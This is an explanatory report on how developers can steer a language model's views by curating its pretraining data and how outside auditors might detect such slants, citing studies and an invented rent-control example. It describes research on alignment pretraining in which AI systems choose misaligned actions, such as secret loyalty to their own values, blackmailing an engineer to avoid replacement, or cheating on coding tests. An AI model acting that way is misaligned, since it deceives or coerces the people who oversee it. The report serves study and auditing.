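# Detecting values put into a language model by curating its pretraining data

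## What corpus curation is and what an outside auditor can see

A large language model gets most of its knowledge, and part of the outlook its answers express, from its pretraining corpus, the text on which its developer first trains it. Corpus curation means choosing what goes into that corpus by filtering, upsampling, rewriting or adding text. Developers curate mainly because the web is full of spam, duplicates and broken pages. But the same operations can push a model toward a political position, and they happen inside the company before anyone else can use the model. An outside auditor, such as a researcher, a journalist or a regulator without inspection powers, has to infer how the corpus was curated from the finished model.

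### From web page to chatbot

The process begins with a crawl, in which a program follows links across the web and saves the pages it finds. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, ran its crawl from January 2024 to June 2026, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). Developers also license archives, collect users' conversations and generate text with other AI models. Extraction software then removes menus, advertising and code from each crawled page and keeps what looks like the main text.

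Developers next filter the data, removing duplicates, personal information and pages that look unsafe, pornographic or badly written. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) describes this filtering as a combination of fixed rules and trained classifiers. A rule might block a list of domains or count "dirty words" on a page, while a classifier is a smaller model that scores each page for quality. Developers then mix what remains, deciding what share to give to news, source code, scientific papers or social media posts, and how often to repeat scarce material.

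Pretraining itself is an exercise in prediction. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens that actually follow become more probable. In symbols, it lowers the sum

−Σ w(d) · log p(d)

over all documents d, where p(d) is the probability the model gives to the text of d, and w(d) is the number of times d appears in the training run.

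Late in pretraining, many developers switch to a shorter stage on selected text, called midtraining. The result is the base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant through fine-tuning on example answers and through reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers the developer prefers. In the live product, the company usually places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's input.

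Outsiders get very little detail about any of this. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes all of model development in three sentences, which cover pretraining on public, third-party and internally generated data, then midtraining "to improve specific knowledge and capabilities", then post-training. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives much the same account and adds a pretraining cutoff of January 2026.

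### Four ways to change a corpus

Suppose a developer wants its model's answers to oppose rent control. Each method changes a different part of the sum above.

Filtering sets w(d) to zero for some documents. The developer could block the websites of tenants' unions, or train a classifier to recognise arguments for rent control and discard the pages that score high. Ball and Hackemann note that a developer can remove a particular fact or event with keywords and blocked domains, but needs a classifier and more skill to remove a viewpoint. They add that better language models are making viewpoints easier to remove.

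Upsampling raises w(d) or adds more text of the same kind. Suppose a corpus of 10 trillion tokens has 1 billion about rent control, of which 300 million are critical. If the developer includes each critical document five times, the critical text grows to 1.5 billion tokens, while the rest of the text on the topic stays at 700 million. The critical share of the topic rises from 30% to 68%, but the topic's share of the whole corpus rises only from 0.01% to 0.022%. An auditor with good figures for the overall mix, such as the shares of news and code, would see nothing unusual.

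Rewriting keeps a document but changes its wording. For example, a language model could edit news reports on rent control, replacing "tenant protection" with "price ceiling" and adding a paragraph on falling housing supply to each. The number of documents and their subjects stay the same.

A company can add synthetic text that never existed outside the company, such as 100,000 machine-written textbook passages and dialogues in which rent control fails. If the corpus already held text of that kind, adding more also counts as upsampling.

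An auditor can't compare the suspect model with one trained on an uncurated corpus, because no such model exists. A crawler starts from some sites and not others, and it misses whatever publishers have closed to it. SpaceXAI leaves out posts by users of the social network X who opted out of training, and it uses a US government list of piracy sites as a signal when deciding which websites to exclude. A quality classifier favors text similar to the examples of good writing that someone chose for it. These decisions need not have a political aim, but each changes whose views on rent control appear in the corpus and how often. So does the choice between keeping all 400 newspaper reprints of a press release and removing duplicates, which may leave only one copy.

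In this report, a slant therefore means a consistent lean in a model's answers on a topic, measured against a reference the auditor names, such as a survey of the public or a reference model. A reference model is another model that shows what to expect without the suspected curation. Because someone also curated the reference model's corpus, comparing the two models shows the difference between two sets of curation choices.

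### Existence, stage and choice

In public arguments about biased chatbots, people often conflate three questions: whether a slant exists, which training stage produced it, and whether someone chose it.

Suppose a model gives 80 answers out of 100 against rent control and the reference model gives 50. The model is slanted relative to the reference, but this doesn't show which stage of training caused the slant, because the people who rated answers during post-training may have preferred sceptical ones. If the base model has the same slant, the corpus becomes a more likely source. But the corpus may be slanted only because economists, most of whom are critical of rent control, publish a great deal about it. In that case, a developer who never considered the subject would have got the same result.

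In July 2025, users complained that Grok had shifted to the right after xAI changed its system prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that the new prompt instructed the model to assume some information from the media was biased. Someone had written that instruction, but the timing of the shift suggests that the prompt caused it and gives no reason to suspect the corpus. The same month, Grok 4 turned out to search for Musk's views when a user asked for its own. xAI explained, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, so it looked up what the company or Musk might have said. xAI called this an issue and changed the prompts. If that account is right, nobody had decided that Grok should defer to its owner.

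A corpus can also give a model a slant that its developer didn't intend. Ball and Hackemann point to findings that Western models censor themselves when a user writes in Simplified Chinese, and attribute this to the Chinese government's influence over the text available in that language. On that reading, the slant comes from a government's choices rather than those of the companies that trained the models.

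### Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

Developers seldom announce that they intend to change a model's views through its training data, but Elon Musk did. In a post on X on June 20, 2025 (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok to rewrite*), he said that xAI would use Grok 3.5, which might be renamed Grok 4, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", filling in gaps and removing mistakes, and would then retrain on the result. According to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025), he also asked the public for "divisive facts", meaning things that were politically incorrect but true, and some replies offered Holocaust denial. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher whom Musk had dismissed from Twitter, told Axios that changing the training data would be "fairly expensive" but that she would not put it past the company to try.

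In September 2025 Musk described Grok taking a source such as a Wikipedia page, working out what in it was true, partly true, false or missing, and rewriting it. *Elon Musk's 'Grokipedia' cites Wikipedia as a source* (Paoli, 2025) reports that xAI launched Grokipedia the following month, an online encyclopedia of 885,279 machine-generated articles, many of them adapted from Wikipedia. Grokipedia shows that xAI can rewrite sources at the scale of an encyclopedia. It is hard to establish whether the company has trained a model on the output, and Paoli's report ties the rewriting to what readers and users see.

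The company's own publications do not settle it either. At the end of 2025, it disclosed almost nothing about its training data. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of an academic effort to grade AI developers on openness, gave it zero on all twenty training-data indicators, which include data sources, synthetic data, processing methods and outside access. The company disclosed more in its August 2026 summary, a form for the European market. There, SpaceXAI names publicly available internet data as the primary source for Grok 4.5, reports filtering for "quality and safety", and acknowledges using synthetic data from its own models, including Grok 4.3, partly to fill in domains and languages where text is scarce. The summary does not mention a rewritten corpus. But if Grok had rewritten a few billion web pages, the company could have counted them as synthetic or internally generated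 data and filed the same summary, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

Grok 5 was still unreleased in early December 2026, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Musk's data plan for it differs from the 2025 plan. In August he told investors that its training would include SpaceX's records from the past 25 years, with the aim of building the best AI engineer. No published account of Grok's training confirms that the 2025 plan went beyond a stated intention, so anyone who wants to know more has to test the models.

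### What each level of access allows

The auditor's level of access limits what such tests can detect. With black-box access, the auditor sees only the model's text. Grey-box access adds token probabilities, and white-box access includes the weights. White-box access to an assistant may not include its base model, because a company may publish the assistant's weights but withhold the base model's.

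Four of the methods in the table below work as follows. Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to test whether a given document was in its training data. Dataset inference does the same for a whole collection by combining weak signals. A non-membership test checks for positive evidence that a collection was absent from the training data. Data attribution estimates how a model's output would change if the developer removed or reweighted particular documents. Auditors who lack the real corpus can try data attribution on a surrogate corpus of public text.

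| Access | What the auditor has | Tests it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers | Comparing models from different developers; probing for facts or viewpoints the model lacks |
| Grey-box | Answers and token probabilities | The above, plus membership inference, dataset inference, some non-membership tests and some estimates of the corpus's composition |
| White-box | The assistant's weights | The above without the limits of a company's interface, plus data attribution on a surrogate corpus |
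| Released base model | The model before post-training | Comparing the assistant with its own base version, to separate pretraining from post-training |
| Data | The corpus, or records of it | Searching and counting documents, attribution to the actual training text, checking corpus provenance (where the text came from and what the developer did to it) |

An auditor who works through a consumer app is worse off than the first row suggests. The app's answers reflect the system prompt and any web search as well as the model, so a slant in them may have nothing to do with training. In February 2025 an xAI employee changed Grok's prompt so that it would ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI said it had not authorised the change and later reversed it. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* recounts the episode and adds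 that publishing the prompt does not rule out hidden manipulation, because the company can change Grok's responses on its servers.

### A safety measure that also serves censors

Detecting curation would be easier to argue about if curation were simply a bad practice. It is also a safety measure, and the reason is its depth. A model that has learned how to make a pathogen and has then learned to refuse can be talked out of refusing with a jailbreak, a prompt built to get around its safeguards. People who hold the weights can train the refusal away. If the developer removed the instructions from the corpus, there is much less to recover. Ball and Hackemann put the general point strongly: a model cannot generate information that was absent from pretraining unless later training or the prompt supplies it. (The exception has grown more important now that many models can search the web.)

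Their paper reverses this argument. In their view, alignment research, which tries to make AI systems follow human intentions and values, has built "a censor's toolkit", because its methods work equally well for whoever gets to define the values. They rank pretraining filters as the most demanding tool, since these need very large computing resources and control of the training pipeline, and also as the tool with the most fundamental effect. System prompts take few resources and are quick to apply, but their effect is superficial. Post-training falls in between. They observe that some libertarians might welcome jailbreaks as insurance for freedom of information, much like the private networks that let people get around internet censorship. One can extend their reasoning to conclude that jailbreaks offer very little of this protection when the corpus itself has been filtered.

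Their evidence of actual misuse in pretraining is limited. They cite a 2024 Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies begin by filtering out "problematic" information and compiling forbidden keywords, and they mention a "mainstream values corpus" that the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily developed for training local models. The Grok interventions they describe were made mostly through the system prompt. They also consider the objection that the danger is exaggerated, because a government that wants to censor can simply ban foreign models, and liberal democracies have courts and AI legislation. They answer that such protections depend on states being able and willing to enforce them, and that in the United States the First Amendment may even protect a private company that manipulates its own model.

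Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, citing suicides linked to poorly aligned chatbots, the help AI can give criminals and terrorists, and the growing autonomy of AI systems. They ask for disclosure to independent auditors, competition among models, and standard benchmarks for political bias and suppressed information that work without the developer's cooperation. Such benchmarks would help show that a slant exists, but they would be less useful for identifying misuse as Ball and Hackemann define it, which covers violations of human rights and control that serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users. The same code can filter out nerve-agent recipes or accounts of a massacre, and the two uses differ in what the developer chose to remove and why.

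Their ranking of pretraining as the deepest form of control is a judgement about methods. It does not show how many documents it takes to change a model's answers on a contested subject, or how much of that change post-training undoes. Researchers have begun to measure both, in one case by adding stories of well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems to a pretraining corpus.

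## How far curation moves a model's views and what survives post-training

The cleanest way to measure what curation does is to train the same model several times and change only the corpus. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each run taking about 20,000 GPU-hours and costing about $35,000. The study focused on the behaviour of AI systems, a subject the web covers heavily. Much of that text, from science fiction to safety research, depicts AI that deceives people or resists shutdown. The researchers suspected that training on such depictions makes a model more likely to act the same way.

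### Adding and removing text about AI

Each run used 500 billion tokens of web text for pretraining and 50 billion for midtraining. The first model got this corpus unfiltered. For the second, a blocklist removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed hostile non-human minds, about 9% of the pretraining text, and the researchers repeated remaining documents to fill the gap. The other two models got the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems in one model's synthetic documents chose harmful actions, while those in the other's rejected them and the text explained why.

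The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it served the AI's own ends against the wishes of the people in charge. For example, a model designing its successor could make the new system loyal to the developers' specification, or secretly loyal to its own values. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 questions. The researchers drew the other 1,503 from a textbook on AI safety and generated no documents for them, to see whether any effect would carry over to them.

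The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The "assistant" columns give the results after post-training, with a system prompt describing the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Text about AI in the corpus | Base model, main questions | Base model, held-out questions | Assistant, main questions | Assistant, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
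| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned documents added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Misaligned documents added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% | 38% |
| Aligned documents added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Aligned documents added in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 14% | 13% |

In the base models, adding 1% aligned text changed the main result by 36 points, while removing 9% of the corpus changed it by 14. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model did worse because it had seen almost no examples, good or bad, of an AI facing a high-stakes decision. Adding misaligned documents throughout training changed the main result by only 6 points and didn't change the held-out result, perhaps because there are already so many such stories on the web.

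The type of text also mattered. In a separate test, the researchers added about 880 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. The fiction worked much less well than documents about specific dilemmas. The dilemma documents barely changed the base models' scores on a standard test of the Big Five personality traits. Their effect was large on the subject they addressed and small elsewhere, so an auditor who gives a model a general political questionnaire could easily miss curation that targeted only rent control.

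### What was left after post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training: fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. After post-training, the gap between the unfiltered model and the one with aligned documents throughout had shrunk from 36 points to 25, so roughly two-thirds of it remained.

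Midtraining alone produced most of this benefit. With a tenth as much synthetic text, it brought the assistant down to 14%, or 20 of the 25 points. Without a system prompt, however, it produced only half the benefit. The midtraining version then chose the misaligned action 24% of the time, compared with 13% for the full treatment and 35% for the unfiltered model. Adding aligned documents even later worked better. When the researchers mixed 500 million tokens of them into a final billion tokens after midtraining, the assistant scored 9%, the same as with the full treatment. Those documents made up less than 0.1% of all the text used before post-training.

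The model trained on misaligned documents throughout was the worst of the four main base models, at 51%, yet as an assistant it scored 21%, well below the unfiltered model's 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target, because the model has learned to represent it distinctly. Timing seems to matter. When the researchers added misaligned documents only in midtraining or just after it, the assistants scored 42% and 43%, worse than the unfiltered model.

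This explanation is incomplete, because the misalignment rate of the first of these models had already fallen sharply early in midtraining, before any post-training and while the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. The researchers could not explain this early fall. They also trained each version only once, so the figures don't show how much two runs on the same corpus would differ by chance.

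If the result holds up, an auditor cannot tell from a model's slant which way its pretraining data was curated. A developer could fill a corpus with attacks on rent control, post-train the model for balance, and release an assistant that opposes rent control less than its competitors do. Nobody has demonstrated this on a political subject, but nothing in the experiment rules it out.

Differences of this size would be easy to find if an auditor could compare all the models directly. With the conventional 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of catching a real difference, telling 9% from 34% takes about 40 independent questions per model, and telling 45% from 51% takes about 1,100.

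Choosing a reference model is the harder problem. Tice and colleagues also tested OLMo-3 7B, an open model of similar size from another developer, which scored 13% with the assistant prompt. An auditor who used it as the reference would find a gap of only 4 points to the model with aligned documents. The unfiltered model would look about 20 points worse than the reference, although nobody had curated its corpus to make it misaligned. A prompt can also shift a model's score about as much as 5.5 billion tokens of curated text shifted the scores of the other models. Llama-2 7B dropped from 44% to 19% when the researchers added the one-sentence assistant prompt.

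### Reward models that carry values forward

Pretraining can also influence an assistant indirectly, through the tools developers use in post-training. Reinforcement learning often relies on a reward model, which scores answers so that training can favour high-scoring ones. Developers usually make a reward model by fine-tuning an existing language model on human preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, asked how much the original model's values still affect the scores.

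The researchers took ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. For 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a possible answer. They then compared the ranks of two groups of words from a psychological dictionary: agency words, such as "success" and "capability", which concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships. Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, so the models weren't just ranking certain words higher regardless of the question. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) were 0.40 to 0.43, which statisticians usually call small to medium and which means that the averages differed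 by about two-fifths of a standard deviation.

The same split appeared in the token probabilities of the underlying models, both before and after their developers' own post-training. To measure it, the researchers used a result from the theory of reinforcement learning. Suppose one model gives the answer y a probability of p(y) and another gives it q(y). Up to scale and a constant, the difference log q(y) − log p(y) is the reward that would turn the first model into the second. Rare tokens that neither model would ever produce can make this difference enormous, so the researchers weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

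½ (p(y) + q(y)) · (log q(y) − log p(y))

They checked the measure by fine-tuning a Gemma model to favour ten words related to authority, and the measure recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried. In all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" on the Llama side, and the gap generally grew with model size. The calculation needs only token probabilities, so an auditor with grey-box access could repeat it.

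Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical preference data and settings. The gap between the two families narrowed early in training and then levelled off. The families came close together after about 100,000 preference pairs, but reward models based on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, still differed from both at that point. Another research group's Llama and Gemma reward models kept a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though that group used a method designed to preserve more of the original model.

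This is good evidence about when the difference arises, since the split was there before post-training. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the corpus, because Llama and Gemma differ in architecture and training recipe as well as training text, and the study did not vary any of these separately. The study also measured the scores, not assistants trained on them, and it gives no reason to think the split came from anyone at Meta preferring freedom to love.

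### Fine-tuning and political stances

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They started from four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama-3 family and two from Qwen3. At regular points during post-training, they had each model answer 550 questions five times each, on 11 topics including immigration, abortion and climate change. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

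Fine-tuning quickly set the models' stances. When the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the neutral share of its answers on immigration rose by 38 points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised the supportive share by 15 points. These shifts matched the datasets' own leanings, though neither dataset's makers had set out to teach a view on immigration. About 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

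Preference training came next, with two widely used datasets and three algorithms. Bhatia and colleagues describe its effect as minimal, which fits most of their results, but one algorithm raised the supportive share on climate change by 27 points. They attribute the generally small effect to the datasets, whose preferred and rejected answers usually take the same stance and differ in style or length. To test this, they built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answers were marked as preferred, DPO increased support on immigration by 53 points. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that penalises departures from the fine-tuned model, hardly changed it.

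### Whether the findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the experiments' designs. Tice and colleagues varied the corpus and kept post-training fixed. Bhatia and colleagues took their base models as given, varied post-training, and explicitly left the role of pretraining for later work. Both can be right if, for example, two base models oppose rent control in 80 and 50 answers out of 100, and the same fine-tuning brings them down to 40 and 20. Fine-tuning has then moved the models by 40 and 30 points, more than the 20 points that still separate them, but that remaining gap is entirely due to differences between the base models.

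Studies that directly track whether the effect persists disagree, and the amount of training data is one likely reason. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked compassion for animals with good outcomes. The model scored 77% on their test of reasoning about animal welfare, against 40% for a version trained on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. Their documents contained about 5 million tokens, a thousandth of what Tice and colleagues added in pretraining. They also updated only a small set of extra weights, which takes less compute than full training.

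Timing is another possible reason. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of a corpus's documents, each assessing the preceding text against a written constitution, or list of values. The comments added only 0.55% to the training text. One model was trained on them from the first token and another only in midtraining, and both then had the same fine-tuning. The researchers tested both models on moral dilemmas that neither the comments nor the fine-tuning had targeted. With 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the model given the comments early chose the risky option about 4 percentage points less often than the one given them late. With 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the difference was 19 points, and the model given the comments late did no better than one trained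 on an ordinary corpus.

That is hard to reconcile with the finding that midtraining produces most of the effect. Differences between the tests may explain some of the conflict. Tice and colleagues' documents described situations much like those in their questions, whereas Minder and colleagues were looking for a change in broader priorities. The late comments worked at least as well as the early ones for resistance to jailbreaks, which the fine-tuning data addressed directly. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied when safety measures such as removing or rephrasing harmful text began. Under standard text generation, starting after 20% to 60% of pretraining, rather than at the beginning, often produced the most robust models, and the advantage was clearest after later, harmless fine-tuning.

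How much of a slant shows after post-training also depends on how closely the fine-tuning data matches the corpus. The early version's advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning answers came from the same constitution and had a similar first-person style. With ordinary answers the advantage largely stayed hidden, so a slant can be present in a base model but show up weakly in the assistant.

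In a further experiment, closer to what an auditor needs, Minder and colleagues removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then checked whether the finished model would still cite it. Averaged over five articles, the model with early comments did so at 21% of its usual rate, while a model with ordinary pretraining never did. The citations could not have come from fine-tuning, so they must have come from pretraining. An outside auditor would struggle to repeat this test, because it requires knowing exactly what the fine-tuning data left out.

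### Larger models and heavier reinforcement learning

These experiments used small models and light post-training, whereas Minder and colleagues note that leading companies already use about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a test closer to commercial practice. The company trained two versions of a model the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, one on aligned documents and the other on misaligned ones. It then applied fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. It also trained a third version without the documents.

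On the original multiple-choice questions, the three versions still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. The order did not hold on more realistic tests, which included conversations chosen to elicit deception and programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. On one chat test, the version trained on misaligned documents behaved better than the one trained on aligned documents. Both did at least as well as the third version on all the chat tests, and OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have worked by making the subject of alignment more prominent. This resembles the awkward result in the smaller models.

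Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, had more success at Anthropic. They trained a Claude base model on documents about the company's constitution for Claude and on stories about admirable AI systems. In a test where an AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But Anthropic's post-training also teaches the values in the constitution, whereas OpenAI deliberately left safety training out of its experiment. The documents also differed, so comparing the two results doesn't show what makes an effect last.

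Evidence from other large models suggests that reinforcement learning changes values mainly when its rewards target them. Google DeepMind gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, and on most safety tests they behaved much like the released products. This agrees with Bhatia and colleagues on the importance of fine-tuning, but it doesn't show whether the behavior came from fine-tuning or pretraining, since both versions of each model had both. By contrast, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded an OpenAI model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and saw improvements across dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training (*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, 2026).

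Geodesic Research, the group behind Tice and colleagues' experiments, now writes that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" once a model goes through commercial post-training. It says that alignment has already deteriorated in replications, and that researchers have yet to seriously test how well good early training holds up against reinforcement learning for capabilities. The group has begun such tests, mostly on an open model with 120 billion parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic added their documents after pretraining, so neither result shows what would happen to a slant present in a frontier model's corpus from the start. Until someone tests that, an auditor of a heavily post-trained model should prepare for differences of a few points, which take a thousand questions to detect rather than forty.

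### Political views

Most of this evidence concerns safety, and political views may behave differently. Developers work hard to train models not to deceive or blackmail people, so post-training strongly targets the behaviour these experiments measured. It may target views on topics such as rent control less, in which case a slant from the corpus could survive more easily. Or it may move models towards neutrality on every contested subject, as training on WildChat did on immigration. None of these experiments varied the political content of a full pretraining corpus.

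The closest experiment is a small one in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). They trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on different synthetic documents. One set explained a preference for certain cheeses by their affordability, and the other explained the same preference by pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese, with statements such as "I prefer cream cheese over Brie". Afterwards, the first copy favoured affordable options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese conversations.

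An inspector who read all the fine-tuning data in that experiment would have found nothing political in it. A test of the model before fine-tuning might also have understated the slant. But the result may not carry over to commercial models, because the experiment added the documents after the main training and the fine-tuning was narrow, while a commercial model goes through far more training on far more varied material. The same caution applies to research that continued a model's pretraining on Chinese state media, which also added political text after the main training.

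Political content can also remain inside a model without appearing in its answers. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes an experiment that altered a model's internal activity along directions associated with Democratic or Republican positions. In the base model, this produced partisan text. In the post-trained version, the same change moved an internal measure of partisanship by the same amount, but the text stayed balanced. An auditor with only black-box access would have recorded no slant. But the finding rests on 12 prompts, and nobody had curated the corpus to favour either party. Any model trained on American web text would probably learn to distinguish Democratic from Republican positions.

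## Comparing a model with its own base version

When a developer publishes both the base model and the assistant, an auditor can measure a slant before and after post-training. A slant found only in the assistant suggests post-training as the source, while one already present in the base model suggests pretraining or midtraining. The auditor doesn't need access to the corpus, but does need a second pair of models as a reference and a way to question the base models.

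### The procedure

The auditor first writes questions on the suspect topic, here rent control, and on control topics. Some controls should be close to the suspect topic, such as housing subsidies and the minimum wage, and others remote, such as daylight saving time. Controls are needed because models differ in general habits, including how readily they disagree with any statement. If the target model rejects proposals of every kind more often than other models do, its opposition to rent control is not evidence of curation on that subject. The close controls also show whether a slant extends to related topics. The auditor should fix the questions and scoring before seeing any answers, because anyone who checks enough topics will find a striking gap on one of them by chance.

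The auditor then puts the questions to the base and assistant versions of both the target and a reference model of similar size and age. The difference between the reference model's two versions shows how much ordinary post-training changes answers on these topics.

The auditor should count neutral answers separately, because post-training tends to produce more of them. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three open models on political questions. The neutral share rose from 3% to 22% for Gemma 3, from 0% to 11% for Llama 3.1 and from 5% to 16% for Qwen2.5. Suppose a base model opposes rent control in 62 answers out of 100 and supports it in 38, while the assistant opposes it in 50, supports it in 30 and stays neutral in 20. Opposition has dropped by 12 points as a share of all answers, but has barely changed as a share of the answers that take a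 side, from 62% to 62.5%. The auditor should report both figures, because users see the neutral answers too, and the questions on which the assistant still takes a side may not be typical.

### Questioning a base model

Base models often respond to the format of a question more than to its content. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues gave three base models multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys and recorded the option number to which each model assigned the highest probability. In every set of questions, the models chose the first option at least 94.9% of the time. The researchers decided that such choices could not count as value preferences and left the base models out of their analysis.

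Repeating each question with the options in different orders cancels out a preference for the first option. The remaining score may be close to zero, which is easy to mistake for balance. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) shuffled options this way on the Political Compass questionnaire and interpreted a small score mainly as a weak signal.

Completions suit a base model better. The auditor supplies the start of a document, such as "After ten years of rent control, the city's housing market", samples a few hundred continuations and has people or a classifier rate the stance of each. But the opening also sets the genre. A base model will continue an economics column much like a typical economics column, and a tenants' newsletter much like a typical newsletter, so the auditor needs openings from many genres, with separate results for each. Many continuations will also drift from the subject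 without taking a position.

A few-shot prompt places several answered questions before the real one so that the model follows the pattern and gives a usable answer. The examples may also influence which answer it gives. If most of the example answers are "agree", the model becomes more likely to agree with the next statement, and political examples can suggest what kind of person is answering. The examples should therefore cover uncontroversial matters, contain equal numbers of each answer and appear in varying order.

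With grey-box access, the auditor can skip generation and compare the probabilities of two opposed statements. For the opening "Rent control does more", the score would be

s = log p("harm than good") − log p("good than harm")

But "more harm than good" is a stock phrase, which a model will favour whatever the subject. The auditor can correct for this by subtracting the score for a neutral opening, such as "The policy does more". Suppose the model gives the two endings probabilities of 0.30 and 0.02 after "Rent control", and 0.15 and 0.01 after "The policy". The first ending is 15 times as probable in both cases, so the corrected score is zero, although the uncorrected score suggested a bias against rent control. Even a corrected score measures only which text the model predicts, which can include claims that its sources quoted only to rebut.

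A careful measurement takes a great deal of repetition. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, took 239 statements from voting-advice applications in seven European countries. They added paraphrases, a negation and a reversed version of each, combined all the versions with 12 prompts and sampled every combination 30 times, which gave 2,160 answers per statement. A model's stance on a policy is then the average of

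a · r

over the relevant statements, where r runs from −1 (the model disagrees) to 1 (it agrees), and a is 1 or −1 depending on whether agreement means supporting the policy. A model that agrees with everything ends up near zero, since it also agrees with the reversed statements.

Even with this much sampling, the base models gave weak signals. OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Falcon 2 each showed no statistically significant stance on two of eight policy issues. Pythia, an older base model, showed none on four of the issues and often gave unusable answers.

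The auditor should use the same method to question all four models. An auditor who questions the base model through completions and the assistant through chat can't tell whether differences in their answers come from post-training or from the method of questioning.

### An invented example

In this invented example, each score is the percentage of answers that oppose rent control.

| | Target | Reference | Gap |
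|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62 | 50 | 12 |
| Assistant | 65 | 52 | 13 |
| Change in post-training | +3 | +2 | +1 |

If the effects of the training stages were additive, earlier training would account for 12 of the assistant's 13 points and post-training for one. With 1,000 independent answers from each model, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8 to 16 points for the base models' gap and from about −5 to 7 points for the one-point change. The auditor could be confident that the target's base model leans against rent control relative to the reference, but could not tell whether post-training had widened or narrowed the gap.

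These figures suggest that the slant entered before post-training, but they do not prove it. Post-training could have erased the base model's slant and given the assistant another of about the same size. This is more plausible because a developer's data can lean the same way at every stage. In OLMo 3's public training data, Ceron and colleagues found 1.8 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the main pretraining corpus, and 6.3 for every one in the fine-tuning data. The model's stances pointed in the same direction before and after post-training, and either set of data could have produced the assistant's lean.

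The effect of post-training also depends on where the model starts. Liu and colleagues showed this using 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans disagree. They fine-tuned copies of a Llama base model on 11 sets of answers, ranging from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic. Of the questions on which a copy sided with either party, it agreed with the Democratic majority on between 0% and 99%, depending on the copy. They then trained each copy further, again varying the mix of answers.

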